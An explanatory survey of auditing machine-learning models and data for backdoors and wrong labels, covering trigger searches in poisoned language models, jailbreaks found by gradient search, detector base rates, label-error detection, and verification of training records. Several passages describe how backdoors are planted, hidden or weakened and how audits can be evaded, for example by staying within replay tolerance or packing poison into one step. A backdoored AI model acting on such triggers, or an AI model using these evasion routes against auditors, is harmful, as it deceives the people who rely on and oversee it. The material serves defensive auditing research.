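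Hughes and colleagues report that three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger, though they describe only two of them. One chooses five tokens that, added to a harmful request, make the model likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". The other also tries to suppress the model's internal signal for refusal. The searches found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. Jailbreaks also exist for models without a backdoor.

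A simpler method did better. The researchers added the true trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens. They inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the planted behaviour appeared. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

This shows that an effective trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but a real inspector would first have to think of it. The researchers also inserted the candidates where the trigger had appeared in training, which an inspector would not know. An inspector could in principle test a model's entire vocabulary for a single-token trigger, but even 24,000 candidates with 150 prompts each require 3.6 million answers. Combining the same candidates into two-token phrases yields 576 million possibilities.

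Ranking first among the candidates was not always meaningful either. In one model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates also made it call harmful messages safe. In another model, the true trigger ranked 345th, behind hundreds of strings that worked better by accident.

Hughes and colleagues tried to separate planted triggers from accidental jailbreaks by measuring how strongly the model's refusal signal depends on its input and its weights together. This measure is large when a model refuses a request. It dropped sharply for most planted triggers, which seem to bypass the refusal mechanism, but much less for most other strings that produced the behaviour. The result is promising, but the researchers report their main result with a more lenient cut-off for this drop than the one they define, so it is unclear how well the method would work on new models.

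Some poisoned models had side effects that might alert an inspector who never finds the trigger. Several were vulnerable to a wide range of jailbreaks. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10 points, while the averages on three other benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points. Models trained to answer harmful requests did worse on TruthfulQA, and those trained to be negative did better. But these shifts are relative to a copy with the same fine-tuning and no poison, which the inspector in this scenario doesn't have, and many models without backdoors are also easy to jailbreak.

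Backdoors can also spread to related triggers, which makes them easier to find. One model trained on phrases that referred to Joe Biden also showed the planted behaviour for "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in up to 97% of tests. An inspector who tried politicians' names would have had several chances to notice this backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Bullwinkel and colleagues that extracts memorised poisoned examples directly from a model's weights, without guessing. However, it assumes that the trigger is one fixed phrase at the beginning of every poisoned prompt.

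### Weak backdoors

Ranking candidates by attack success rate works poorly for a backdoor that seldom activates. Many of the backdoors in *ToxScreen* were weak. The best one for a negative tone worked on 83% of triggered prompts in the smallest model but only 8% in the largest. A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who tries repeatedly. If each attempt independently has an 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 81%.

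Attempts to hide a backdoor often weaken it. Berta and colleagues simulated a company that trains a clean model, then trains a poisoned one to imitate the clean model's logits on ordinary images. The closer the imitation, the harder the backdoor was to activate. In a test that mixed these models with ordinary backdoored ones and clean ones, the mystery-shopping method scored 0.72, which means it judged 43 of 50 models correctly.

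Hughes and colleagues tried a similar technique on four of their smaller language models. The average attack success rate of the backdoor for harmful requests fell from 39% to 9%. But the backdoor for a negative tone still worked about 68% of the time, excluding runs on the largest of the four models, which the technique damaged. Neither an attacker nor an inspector can therefore be sure whether hiding a backdoor will weaken it.

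### What a positive verdict means

Published detection rates are often a poor guide to what a buyer should expect. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence and tries to evade it. Most of the papers did not discuss how the defence affects a clean model.

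Abad and colleagues also ran three detectors on ten poisoned models. The detectors recognised backdoors with a simple visible patch but missed those from a clean-label attack called Narcissus. The detectors used their default settings, so careful tuning might have improved the results. All ten models were poisoned, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate.

In the Rayan AI Contest, hosted by Sharif University of Technology, detectors had to distinguish backdoored image classifiers from clean ones. They had one minute per model and a few clean images, with no information about the type of attack. The best entry classified 79% of the models correctly, and the tenth best 65%.

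*No Trust Issues Here* (Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up, which scored 78%. It uses a form of trigger inversion that alters the signals inside the network rather than the image. For each class, it adjusts the output of an early layer until the model is as confident in that class as possible. It then checks whether the highest of these confidence scores is an outlier, and reports a backdoor if a score that high would have a probability below 8% under an assumed distribution. The team chose this distribution because it best separated clean models from backdoored ones. The false-alarm rate would be 8% only if the scores of clean models followed it.

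Suppose that a buyer uses a detector as good as the winner. The contest results give only overall accuracy, so let us assume that the detector catches 79% of corrupted models and passes 79% of clean ones. If 1 model in 1,000 is corrupted, then 100,000 models give these results:

| | Detector reports a backdoor | Detector reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted models | 79 | 21 | 100 |
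| Clean models | 20,979 | 78,921 | 99,900 |
| All models | 21,058 | 78,942 | 100,000 |

Only 79 of the 21,058 positive verdicts, or about 0.4%, are correct. A positive verdict raises the probability of corruption from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 267, and a negative one lowers it to about 1 in 3,760. A buyer who rejected every model with a positive verdict would reject a fifth of the clean models and still accept 21 corrupted ones.

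The probability that a flagged model is corrupted depends heavily on the prior probability. If the buyer had reason to think that 1 in 10 of a supplier's models were corrupted, a positive result from the same detector would raise the probability to 29%.

When corrupted models are rare, most of a detector's positive verdicts can be wrong even if its AUC is high. A detector that ranks 1% of clean models above every corrupted model and the rest below has an AUC of 0.99. But if there are 100 corrupted models and 99,900 clean ones, a buyer who wants to catch all the corrupted models must also flag 999 clean ones, so only 9% of the positive verdicts are correct.

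If one in 1,000 models is corrupted, a detector that catches 90% of them would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of its positive verdicts to be right. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, an evaluator would have to test the detector on more than 3,300 clean models without a false alarm, by the rule of three. The largest hidden test set in TrojAI had 504 models. If half of them were clean, an evaluator who saw no false alarms could conclude only that the rate was below about 1.2%, at the same confidence level.

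Even if five detectors with the assumed 79% rates made independent errors and all flagged a model as corrupted, the probability of corruption would be only 43%. Real detectors are unlikely to err independently, because a natural shortcut in a clean model can cause false positives in several of them at once.

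## Finding wrong labels when the training data can be examined

An auditor with the training data can compare each label with its example. Doing this by hand is slow. Larson and Leach's volunteers took about two years to do it for 400,000 pages. Automatic methods score how suspicious each label looks, so that people can check the most likely errors first.

Researchers usually compare such scores by their AUC, which here is the chance that a random wrong label scores higher than a random right one. Even with a high AUC, finding the wrong labels can mean checking many right ones. Suppose that 500 of 50,000 labels are wrong and a score has an AUC of 0.95. On average, 5% of the right labels, or about 2,475, then rank above a wrong one.

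### Why fitted errors look correct

The obvious signs of a wrong label are a high loss, low confidence in the recorded class, and a prediction that disagrees with the label. All three disappear once the network has memorised the label, because it then predicts the wrong label confidently and the loss is close to zero.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured how quickly these signs disappear. They fine-tuned image networks on the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N and audited 5,000 training images, of which 39.4% had wrong labels. After two epochs, one network's predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the labels, almost exactly the true error rate. After 40 epochs they disagreed with 0.6%, so an auditor who relied on disagreement would have concluded that the labels were nearly perfect. The loss still partly separated wrong labels from right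 ones, with an AUC of 0.76, because the network had fitted the wrong labels slightly less closely.

One way to find wrong labels is to record the loss of every example throughout training. *CTRL* (Yue and Jha, 2022) clusters the resulting loss curves and treats the clusters with the highest losses as wrong labels. In an example on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the average loss on wrong labels stayed roughly flat for a long time while the loss on right labels fell. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many scores of this kind. The most reliable score averages the model's probabilities over all epochs and measures how far the most probable other class exceeds the recorded one, though no score was best in every setting.

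### Confident learning

A model cannot have memorised the label of an example it was not trained on. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) introduced, therefore divides the training data into parts, typically four. It trains a model on three parts, uses it to predict the fourth, and repeats this until every part has been predicted.

The method then sets a threshold for each class $j$, equal to the average probability of $j$ among the examples $X_j$ that carry that label:

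$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j \mid x)$$

If an example's probability for one or more classes reaches the threshold for that class, the method treats the most probable of those classes as correct. It flags the example if that class differs from the recorded label.

In an invented example, the thresholds are 0.90 for "no fluid" and 0.70 for "fluid". A scan labelled "no fluid" that gets 0.75 for "fluid" is suspicious, but a scan labelled "fluid" that gets 0.75 for "no fluid" is not, because the models usually give scans without fluid a much higher "no fluid" score. Separate thresholds keep a class the models are overconfident about from attracting most of the flags.

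Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if the noise is class-conditional, each label is more likely for true members of its class than for members of any other class, and the predicted probabilities are not too far off. Real errors are often not class-conditional, which may be one reason the method missed most of the wrong test labels in RVL-CDIP.

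### TracIn

TracIn, by Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular prediction. Training a network on an example $z$ moves its weights $w$ a small step of size $\eta$ against the gradient, the direction in which the loss $\ell$ on $z$ rises fastest. The same step changes the loss on any other example $z'$. If the two examples' gradients point in similar directions, that loss falls by approximately $\eta\,\nabla\ell(w, z) \cdot \nabla\ell(w, z')$.

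Adding this up over every training step would be too expensive, so TracIn adds it up over $k$ checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \eta_1\, g_1(z) \cdot g_1(z') + \dots + \eta_k\, g_k(z) \cdot g_k(z')$$

Here $g_i(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ at checkpoint $i$, and $\eta_i$ is the step size at that point in training.

To look for wrong labels, the auditor calculates each example's self-influence, which is how much training on that example reduces the model's loss on it. Training on thousands of other dog images reduces the loss on a correctly labelled dog image, but the loss on a dog image labelled "truck" falls mostly when the model trains on that image itself, so its self-influence is high.

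Pruthi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the training labels to the wrong class that scored highest under a model trained on the correct labels. More than 80% of the changed labels were in the top fifth of the ranking. A person who checked those 10,000 images would find over 4,000 errors, compared with about 1,000 in a random sample of the same size.

The choice of checkpoints matters because a network learns different classes at different times. In the CIFAR-10 test, an early checkpoint exposed more mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one exposed more mislabelled trucks. By the end of training, most gradients are small and less informative. Yet *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that users often take only the last checkpoint to save computation. In Li and colleagues' experiment on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, self-influence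 had an AUC of 0.93 with five checkpoints and 0.75 with the last one alone.

### The label-swap audit

A buyer who takes over a model and its training data may have no checkpoints at all. For this case Li and colleagues propose an audit that uses only the final model and the labelled examples. Fitting a wrong label shrinks the example's gradient but largely preserves its pattern, meaning how it is spread over the weights. This pattern depends on the signals that the image produces inside the network and on the error signal that the label sends back. A cat labelled "dog" combines the image signals of a cat with the error signal of a dog, so its pattern is typical of neither class. The audit has four steps:

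1. The auditor computes each example's gradient for some of the network's later layers, takes absolute values and divides by their sum, which removes the size and leaves the pattern.
2. They average the patterns of all examples with the same recorded label to get a typical pattern for each class.
3. For each example, they find the other class whose typical pattern is most similar.
4. They give the example that class as its label, recompute its pattern, and flag the example if the new label fits better than the recorded one.

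In symbols, let $q_i(y)$ be the pattern of example $i$ under label $y$, and $\mu_c$ the typical pattern of class $c$. The fit of a label is

$$m_i(y) = \cos\bigl(q_i(y), \mu_y\bigr) - \max_{c \neq y} \cos\bigl(q_i(y), \mu_c\bigr),$$

where the cosine measures how similar two patterns are. If $y_i$ is the recorded label and $a_i$ the alternative from step 3, the audit flags the example when $m_i(a_i) > m_i(y_i)$. It needs no clean labels, and there is no threshold to choose.

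Li and colleagues tested the audit in 22 image settings and 9 text settings, with five training runs in each. In every setting, it had a higher AUC than any other score they calculated from the final model. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, the networks had fitted 99% to 100% of the errors, and the audit's AUC was 0.94 to 0.96. The loss, the size of the gradient and self-influence had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.76.

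On these labels and the human labels of CIFAR-100N, the audit flagged between 31% and 72% of the errors, depending on the network and dataset, and 94% to 98% of its flags were correct. Removing the flagged examples and retraining raised test accuracy in all 22 image settings, by 11.6 points on average. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than 2 points. Li and colleagues did not report whether the retrained models were better calibrated.

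Confident learning did about as well as the audit overall, with an average AUC of 0.97 compared with 0.96 over 11 settings, but it needed about 23 minutes of extra training, while the audit took 14 seconds. It did much worse when the experimenters relabeled 40% of each CIFAR-100 class as a similar class, with an AUC of 0.69 compared with the audit's 0.94. The mixing relation suggests that this is because models trained on such labels give the correct class a probability of about 60% and the similar class about 40%, so a wrong label gets only a little less probability than a right one, even from a model that wasn't trained on the example.

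### Counting the errors

The share of flagged examples can also serve as an estimate of the error rate. For one of the two image networks, the estimates were:

| Training labels | Truly wrong | Label-swap, 2 epochs | Label-swap, 40 epochs | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 8.3% | 9.2% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 39.4% | 38.8% | 28.9% | 34.3% |
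| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric noise | 58.4% | 59.2% | 54.8% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 40.3% | 19.2% | 34.7% |
| Food-101N (web photos) | 19.2% | 36.1% | 13.1% | 19.8% |

A method's estimate of the error rate equals $\rho R / P$, where $\rho$ is the true error rate, $R$ is the share of errors the method flags, and $P$ is the share of its flags that are correct. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, 39.4% of which were wrong, the audit flagged 72% of the errors and 97% of its flags were correct, so its estimate was $0.394 \times 0.72 / 0.97$, or about 29%. When a model has fitted its labels, the audit flags few correct labels but misses many errors, so its estimate is usually a lower bound.

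A method can estimate the share of wrong labels accurately and still misidentify which ones are wrong. Confident learning estimated the error rate of Food-101N at 19.8%, close to the true 19.2%. But only 46% of the labels it flagged were wrong, so it must also have missed more than half of the errors. The estimate was close because the number of correct labels it flagged happened to be about the same as the number of errors it missed.

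On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100N, the audit's estimates were much better after two epochs than after 40. Even the plain loss is a good score at an early checkpoint. Li and colleagues compared the loss after two epochs with the label-swap audit of the final model in eight settings, and the loss had the higher AUC in seven. A developer who wants others to be able to audit a model could therefore help them a great deal by saving one early checkpoint, provided the model has learned the task by then. After two epochs on Food-101N, the model predicted only about two thirds of its training labels, and the audit flagged many correct labels that the model had not learned yet.

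### Errors that these methods miss

The label-swap audit works worst on the mistakes people are most likely to make. On CIFAR-100N, it found 54% of the errors between dissimilar classes but only 28% of those between similar ones, such as two kinds of tree. On CIFAR-10H, with each image labeled by one random annotator, it found only 16% to 24% of the errors. Most of these errors were on images that other annotators also disagreed about.

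It also did worse on text, with an average AUC of 0.72. Once the language models had fitted their labels, its estimates of the share of wrong labels mostly fell to between 1% and 12%, although the true share was nearly 40%. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that other methods for finding wrong labels, which researchers had mainly tested on artificial errors, also struggled with real errors in datasets that mark objects in photographs.

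Errors that cover a whole subgroup, like those from the intensive-care ward, are even harder to find. Confident learning would train each of its models on other scans from the ward, so the models would learn the same error and their predictions would match the wrong labels. Self-influence would probably be low too, because the ward's other scans carry the same error. The label-swap audit might do better if the network still represents the fluid internally, but Li and colleagues did not test such errors.

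If every cat in a dataset were labeled "dog" and every dog "cat", no method could detect the swap from the pictures and labels alone, because the data would be as consistent as before.

People who know the subject can supply the missing information, but a hospital may not be allowed to show its scans to an outside auditor. Li and colleagues therefore let the owner of the data do most of the computation and send only a few numbers per example, eight if there are two classes. When they tried to reconstruct images from these numbers, they matched 0.67% of the reconstructions to the right image among 1,000, compared with 0.1% by chance. The auditor has to trust that the owner used the same data for the audit and for training.

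### Detecting poisoned examples

Methods that look for a mismatch between label and content can't detect poisoned examples whose labels the attacker left unchanged. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of such examples. Detectors for poisoned data therefore look for other traces of the attack, usually with some examples that the defender has already verified.

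*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 verified clean images per class. The method trains a network on the suspect data and records the signals that each image produces inside it. For each image, it finds the mixture of signals from clean images of the same class that best matches the image's own signals, and subtracts it. The remainder may be harmless variation, but if many images in one class deviate in the same direction, a shared trigger could be the cause. The method picks out any class with an unusually strong common deviation, then flags the images in it that deviate furthest in that direction.

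In tests with twelve kinds of attack on three image collections, the method detected more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average, with false-alarm rates below 2%. Suppose that a detector with rates of 99.5% and 2% examines 50,000 images, of which 1% are poisoned:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 498 | 2 | 500 |
| Clean images | 990 | 48,510 | 49,500 |
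| All images | 1,488 | 48,512 | 50,000 |

Only about a third of the flagged images are poisoned. If 0.1% of the images were poisoned instead of 1%, fewer than 5% of the flags would be right. The share of correct flags also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which Yang and colleagues measured at an average of 1.96% on CIFAR-10 but only 0.23% on Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes. At the lower rate, about 81% of the flags would be right if 1% of the images were poisoned.

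False alarms matter less here than when a buyer judges a whole model, because discarding 990 clean images out of 50,000 usually does little harm. After Yang and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained, the average attack success rate fell below 1%, and overall accuracy was within 0.4 points of what they got by removing exactly the poisoned images. But the false alarms are not spread evenly. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, so if the method flags images only in the target class, a false-alarm rate of 2% across the whole dataset would discard about a fifth of that class's clean images. Accuracy on the target class was 2.3 points lower than when exactly the poisoned images were removed. A flag would also be poor evidence for accusing whoever contributed the image.

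The method assumes that the attacker has a single target class. When the researchers skipped the step that singles out suspicious classes, false alarms rose to between 47% and 63%. The method might therefore work less well against an attacker who poisoned many classes at once, since no single class would stand out. The full method flagged nothing in the original, unpoisoned collections.

Han and colleagues' method needs far fewer verified examples, but two of them must be known poisons. On CIFAR-10, they used two poisons and 20 clean images. A separate network, trained on other pictures, measures how similar each training image is to these 22, and the method removes the image if the two poisons account for at least half of the total similarity weight. In attacks that use 500 correctly labeled poisoned images to make the model misclassify one chosen picture, the method found at least 480 of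 the 500 on average. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, although it removed at most about 1% of all clean images.

It did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but this still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Against four backdoors with correctly labelled training images, the success rate fell from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%, so some of these backdoors remained usable. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisoned images less similar to each other, but they did not test this.

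### From a bad output back to the data

A defender could find the first poisoned examples by working back from a known failure. If the office door camera has let in a stranger it mistook for the manager, an investigator can look for the training images that caused the mistake. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for this. It groups the training examples by their estimated effect on the model, discards the groups that did not contribute to the misclassification, and repeats this on the rest until only the responsible examples remain.

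Across the attacks tested in *Poison Forensics*, more than 98.4% of the examples the tool identified were poisoned, and it found more than 96.8% of all the poisoned examples. A general search at the same poisoning rate would probably be far less precise, because the investigator would not start with an input on which the attack is known to have worked. The results may not carry over to every dataset, since *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that this tool and a similar one did worse when the training data was unbalanced.

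Tracing is also feasible for language models, at least when the developer has published the training data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines why OLMo 2 7B, an open model, complied with harmful requests when distracting text followed them. The researchers ranked all 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from one stage of its training by their likely contribution to this behaviour. The ranking cost about \$30 with their method, \$320 with a gradient-based one and \$500 with a language model as judge. They then changed the training data according to the rankings and retrained the model, the most direct test of whether the examples were responsible.

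Which training examples get blamed for a failure depends on how the investigator measures the failure. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) compared several measures of a model's behaviour, such as its loss on the correct answer or its logit for the wrong one. TracIn consistently worked better with a logit, while another method generally did better with other measures. One test used a backdoor whose trigger worked only in certain contexts. The training data also contained the trigger in harmless contexts with correct answers, so searching for the trigger alone would have flagged these harmless examples too.

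Tracing could also expose the ward's errors, which a search for inconsistent labels would probably miss. Suppose a radiologist notices that the model answered "no fluid" on a bedside scan with obvious fluid. An investigator could use TracIn to find the training examples that pushed the model most strongly towards that answer. Many would probably be scans from the same ward, and a radiologist who looked at a few would see the fluid. But someone has to notice the first wrong answer, and the hospital may never send a physician a scan that the model labeled with 97% confidence.

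## Verifying how a model was trained

Methods for finding wrong labels in disclosed data assume that the developer trained the model only on the data it discloses. Suppose a supplier trains the hospital's X-ray classifier on 100,000 scans, 500 of them poisoned, then deletes those 500 and gives the auditor the other 99,500. The auditor can check every label and will find no trace of the attack.

Retraining the classifier on the disclosed scans would not conclusively show whether the developer had used them. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck* that two runs of the same procedure end with different weights if they start from different random weights, so a mismatch does not prove that the disclosure was false. For a large model, retraining would also cost the auditor as much as the original run cost the developer.

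### Replaying parts of a training record

A training record contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, the random seeds, and checkpoints of the model, so that someone else can repeat the run piece by piece. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers of the largest models keep such records so that inspectors could use retraining to check whether a run had followed agreed rules.

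To test a record, an auditor loads one checkpoint, trains on the batches listed after it, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the two recorded checkpoints and $\hat{W}_i$ is the auditor's result, a common measure of the mismatch is

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\bigr)},$$

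which is the distance between the two results relative to how far the weights moved. If the supplier trained on poisoned scans and left them out of the record, the replay lacks their effect on the weights, and the mismatch should be larger than small differences between chips can explain.

The developer first commits to the record by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record. The auditor then randomly chooses which steps to replay, because the developer must not know them in advance.

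As a simplified example, take a run of 10,000 steps in which the auditor replays each step with a probability of 1%, or about 100 steps in all. Suppose that $k$ steps are false, meaning that they do not follow from the recorded data, and that a replay always exposes a false step. The probability of catching at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^k.$$

The auditor's chance of catching at least one false step is about 63% if there are 100 of them and 95% if there are 300, but only 1% if there is one. Checking later steps won't reveal a false step the auditor missed, because each later step can follow correctly from weights that are already poisoned.

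Replaying the steps that look most unusual may improve an auditor's chance of catching a false one. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested this on language model fine-tuning in *ReplayAudit*, ranking steps by the reported change in loss and the size of the weight update. In runs of 200 steps, the most unusual group included 9 of 15 steps with a falsified learning rate, but only 1 of 15 in which the developer had skipped the update. In two learning-rate tests, an audit with a 90% chance of selecting a false step took 49% and 67% less time with the ranking. When none of the false steps looked unusual, the ranking made the audit 38% slower. A developer could also smooth the reported figures to make false steps look ordinary.

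### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced replay as a way to settle who had trained a model. Someone who steals a finished model has no record of its training, and the researchers argued that forging a record would take at least as much computing as training the model honestly. To save time, the verifier would replay only the largest weight updates, which the researchers expected to occur mainly in forged records.

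Other researchers soon described forgeries that took less computation. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included all the inventors of the method, described forgeries that took even less and worked under many settings of the check. The check had to tolerate some mismatch because chips do not reproduce a run exactly, and a forgery could pass by staying within this tolerance. A forger could also influence which updates the verifier would replay. The team concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version of the method without a better theory of how networks learn.

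Both weaknesses now have partial remedies. If the steps are drawn at random after the developer has committed to the record, the developer can't predict which ones will be selected. Exact replay is also possible in some settings. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit in *ReplayAudit*, using models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Exact replay requires slower training, however. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, puts the slowdown at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters.

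Even a sound Proof-of-Learning would not necessarily reveal hidden data. It is meant to stop people who want to use less computation than training requires, whereas a supplier with something to hide might be willing to use more.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore set a stricter goal, Proof-of-Training-Data. A developer should be unable to pass off a false dataset as the real one, even with far more computing power than the original training run used. They propose two tests in addition to replay.

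The developer must calculate the random seed from hashes of all the training examples, and the seed then determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example produces an unrelated order, which prevents the developer from searching for an innocent dataset that would lead to the same weights. This should also make it harder to plant the undetectable backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues, in which an untrusted trainer tampers only with the random numbers.

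The second test relies on the tendency of a model to fit the examples it has just seen slightly better than new ones. For an example $d$ and weights $W$, Choi and colleagues measure this as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out examples} - \text{loss on } d.$$

On average, $M$ is highest at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on $d$. If a developer invents a checkpoint, or leaves out much of the data listed for it, this peak is missing or weaker. Testing 1% of the examples is enough, and the two new tests use about 1.3% as much computing as training, not counting any replay.

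The memorisation test can only check examples the verifier knows about. In one experiment, researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 and secretly added data to one of the run's 18 segments. In some runs they added 5% computer code, and in others 50% more text of the usual kind. The memorisation test detected neither. But the additions made the weights move unusually far in that segment, so the verifier could identify which segment to replay, and the replay exposed the mismatch.

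A smaller addition to the training data might not change the weights enough to be detected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not catch small additions and so cannot yet reveal an inserted backdoor. This is a serious gap, because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to create a backdoor.

The method also requires a great deal of trust in the verifier, who receives the training data, weights and code and must keep them secret. The verifier needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. A hospital might accept such an inspection by a regulator, but a supplier is unlikely to offer it to every customer.

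### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Garg, Goel and colleagues apply this to training in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. The developer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves, without showing the verifier either one, that running the stated procedure on the dataset produced the model.

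The developer writes the whole calculation as equations between whole numbers. The verifier can then check many equations at once with random challenges. A simpler, related check shows why this works. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, gives $C$. The verifier picks a random column of numbers $r$ and checks whether $A(Br) = Cr$, which takes far less work than multiplying the tables. If even one entry of $C$ is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ.

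Proofs of this kind can cover every step, so a single false step would almost certainly fail, compared with the 1% chance of catching it in the replay example. But producing them is slow:

| System | What the developer proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | One step of ordinary training | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One step of LoRA fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |
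| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | One step of LoRA fine-tuning, with data from a committed list | Size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | The finished model's score on a text of 512 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the Kaizen figure, and the survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports the others. The hardware and settings differ, so the times are only roughly comparable. A VeriLoRA proof takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days. Checking a finished proof typically takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds.

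Existing systems also replace the usual arithmetic of AI chips with a form that is easier to prove, which can change the model slightly. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that this raised the expected calibration error by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. The increase is small, but a developer who certifies a model this way should measure its calibration again.

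Nobody has yet produced a proof covering a complete training run of one of the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that current techniques would make such a run about 500,000 times as expensive. They propose a cheaper design in which the developer publishes hashes during training and later proves only the parts that an auditor picks at random. Independent devices would record the traffic between the developer's computers, because otherwise the developer could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. They expect, but have not measured, that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, excluding the proofs. They estimate that a working prototype is about three years away.

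Two other systems need less computation because they prove something weaker than the correctness of each training step. In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses test data, then proves how well the model performs on that data. A hospital could use this to check a secret model against freshly labelled scans. But the proof does not cover the training data, and a test without the trigger would miss a backdoor here too. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) links a model to a dataset that an authority has signed. The proof is equally valid if the signed dataset has wrong labels.

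A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the developer or the maker of its chips, but the user still has to trust that the cryptographic assumptions hold and that the software correctly translates the training procedure into equations.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, return to random replay but have the developer's own machines do it during training. Special attestation software supervises the replays and signs the results. The process has six steps:

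1. The attestation software generates a random number that is valid for one run, and the developer commits to the starting weights and the training code.
2. At each training step, the software records fingerprints of the data, the weights and the optimiser's internal state, and afterwards fingerprints of the new weights and state.
3. Only when these are fixed does a pseudorandom rule decide whether to replay the step. In the main tests, it selected 1% of steps.
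4. The developer's machine repeats each selected step with the committed code, and the software compares the two results.
5. The software signs every entry and links it to the one before, so nobody can later change or remove an entry without breaking the chain.
6. A verifier checks the chain and confirms that the released weights match a fingerprint in it.

A developer cannot keep rerunning the training until the random draw misses all the false steps, because the verifier accepts only one attempt for each of these numbers and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

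The record also contains fingerprints of all short stretches of the training text. A verifier who has a text can compute its fingerprints and look for them in the record. An inclusion query checks that the developer used a text, and an exclusion query checks that it did not. If the developer discloses the training data, a verifier can make both kinds of query. If only the weights are public, a verifier can still check that a test's questions were not in the training data. The fingerprints match only exact wording, so an exclusion query would probably miss a rephrased test question.

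For a language model with 2.02 billion parameters, the method lengthened training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. This is far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof of each step would add. Liu and Sharma have not tested larger models.

When 1% of steps were replayed, the system was almost certain to detect undeclared data in the amounts that known poisoning attacks use. It also caught additions that the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues tends to miss. But the experimenters spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, which produces many false steps. The 250 documents of Souly and colleagues, roughly 420,000 tokens, would fit in a single step of Choi and colleagues' model, which processed 491,520 tokens per step. One step is probably too few to plant a lasting backdoor, but if 20 were enough, replaying 1% of steps would catch the attacker only 18% of the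 time. Replaying 10% would raise this to 88% but take more computation.

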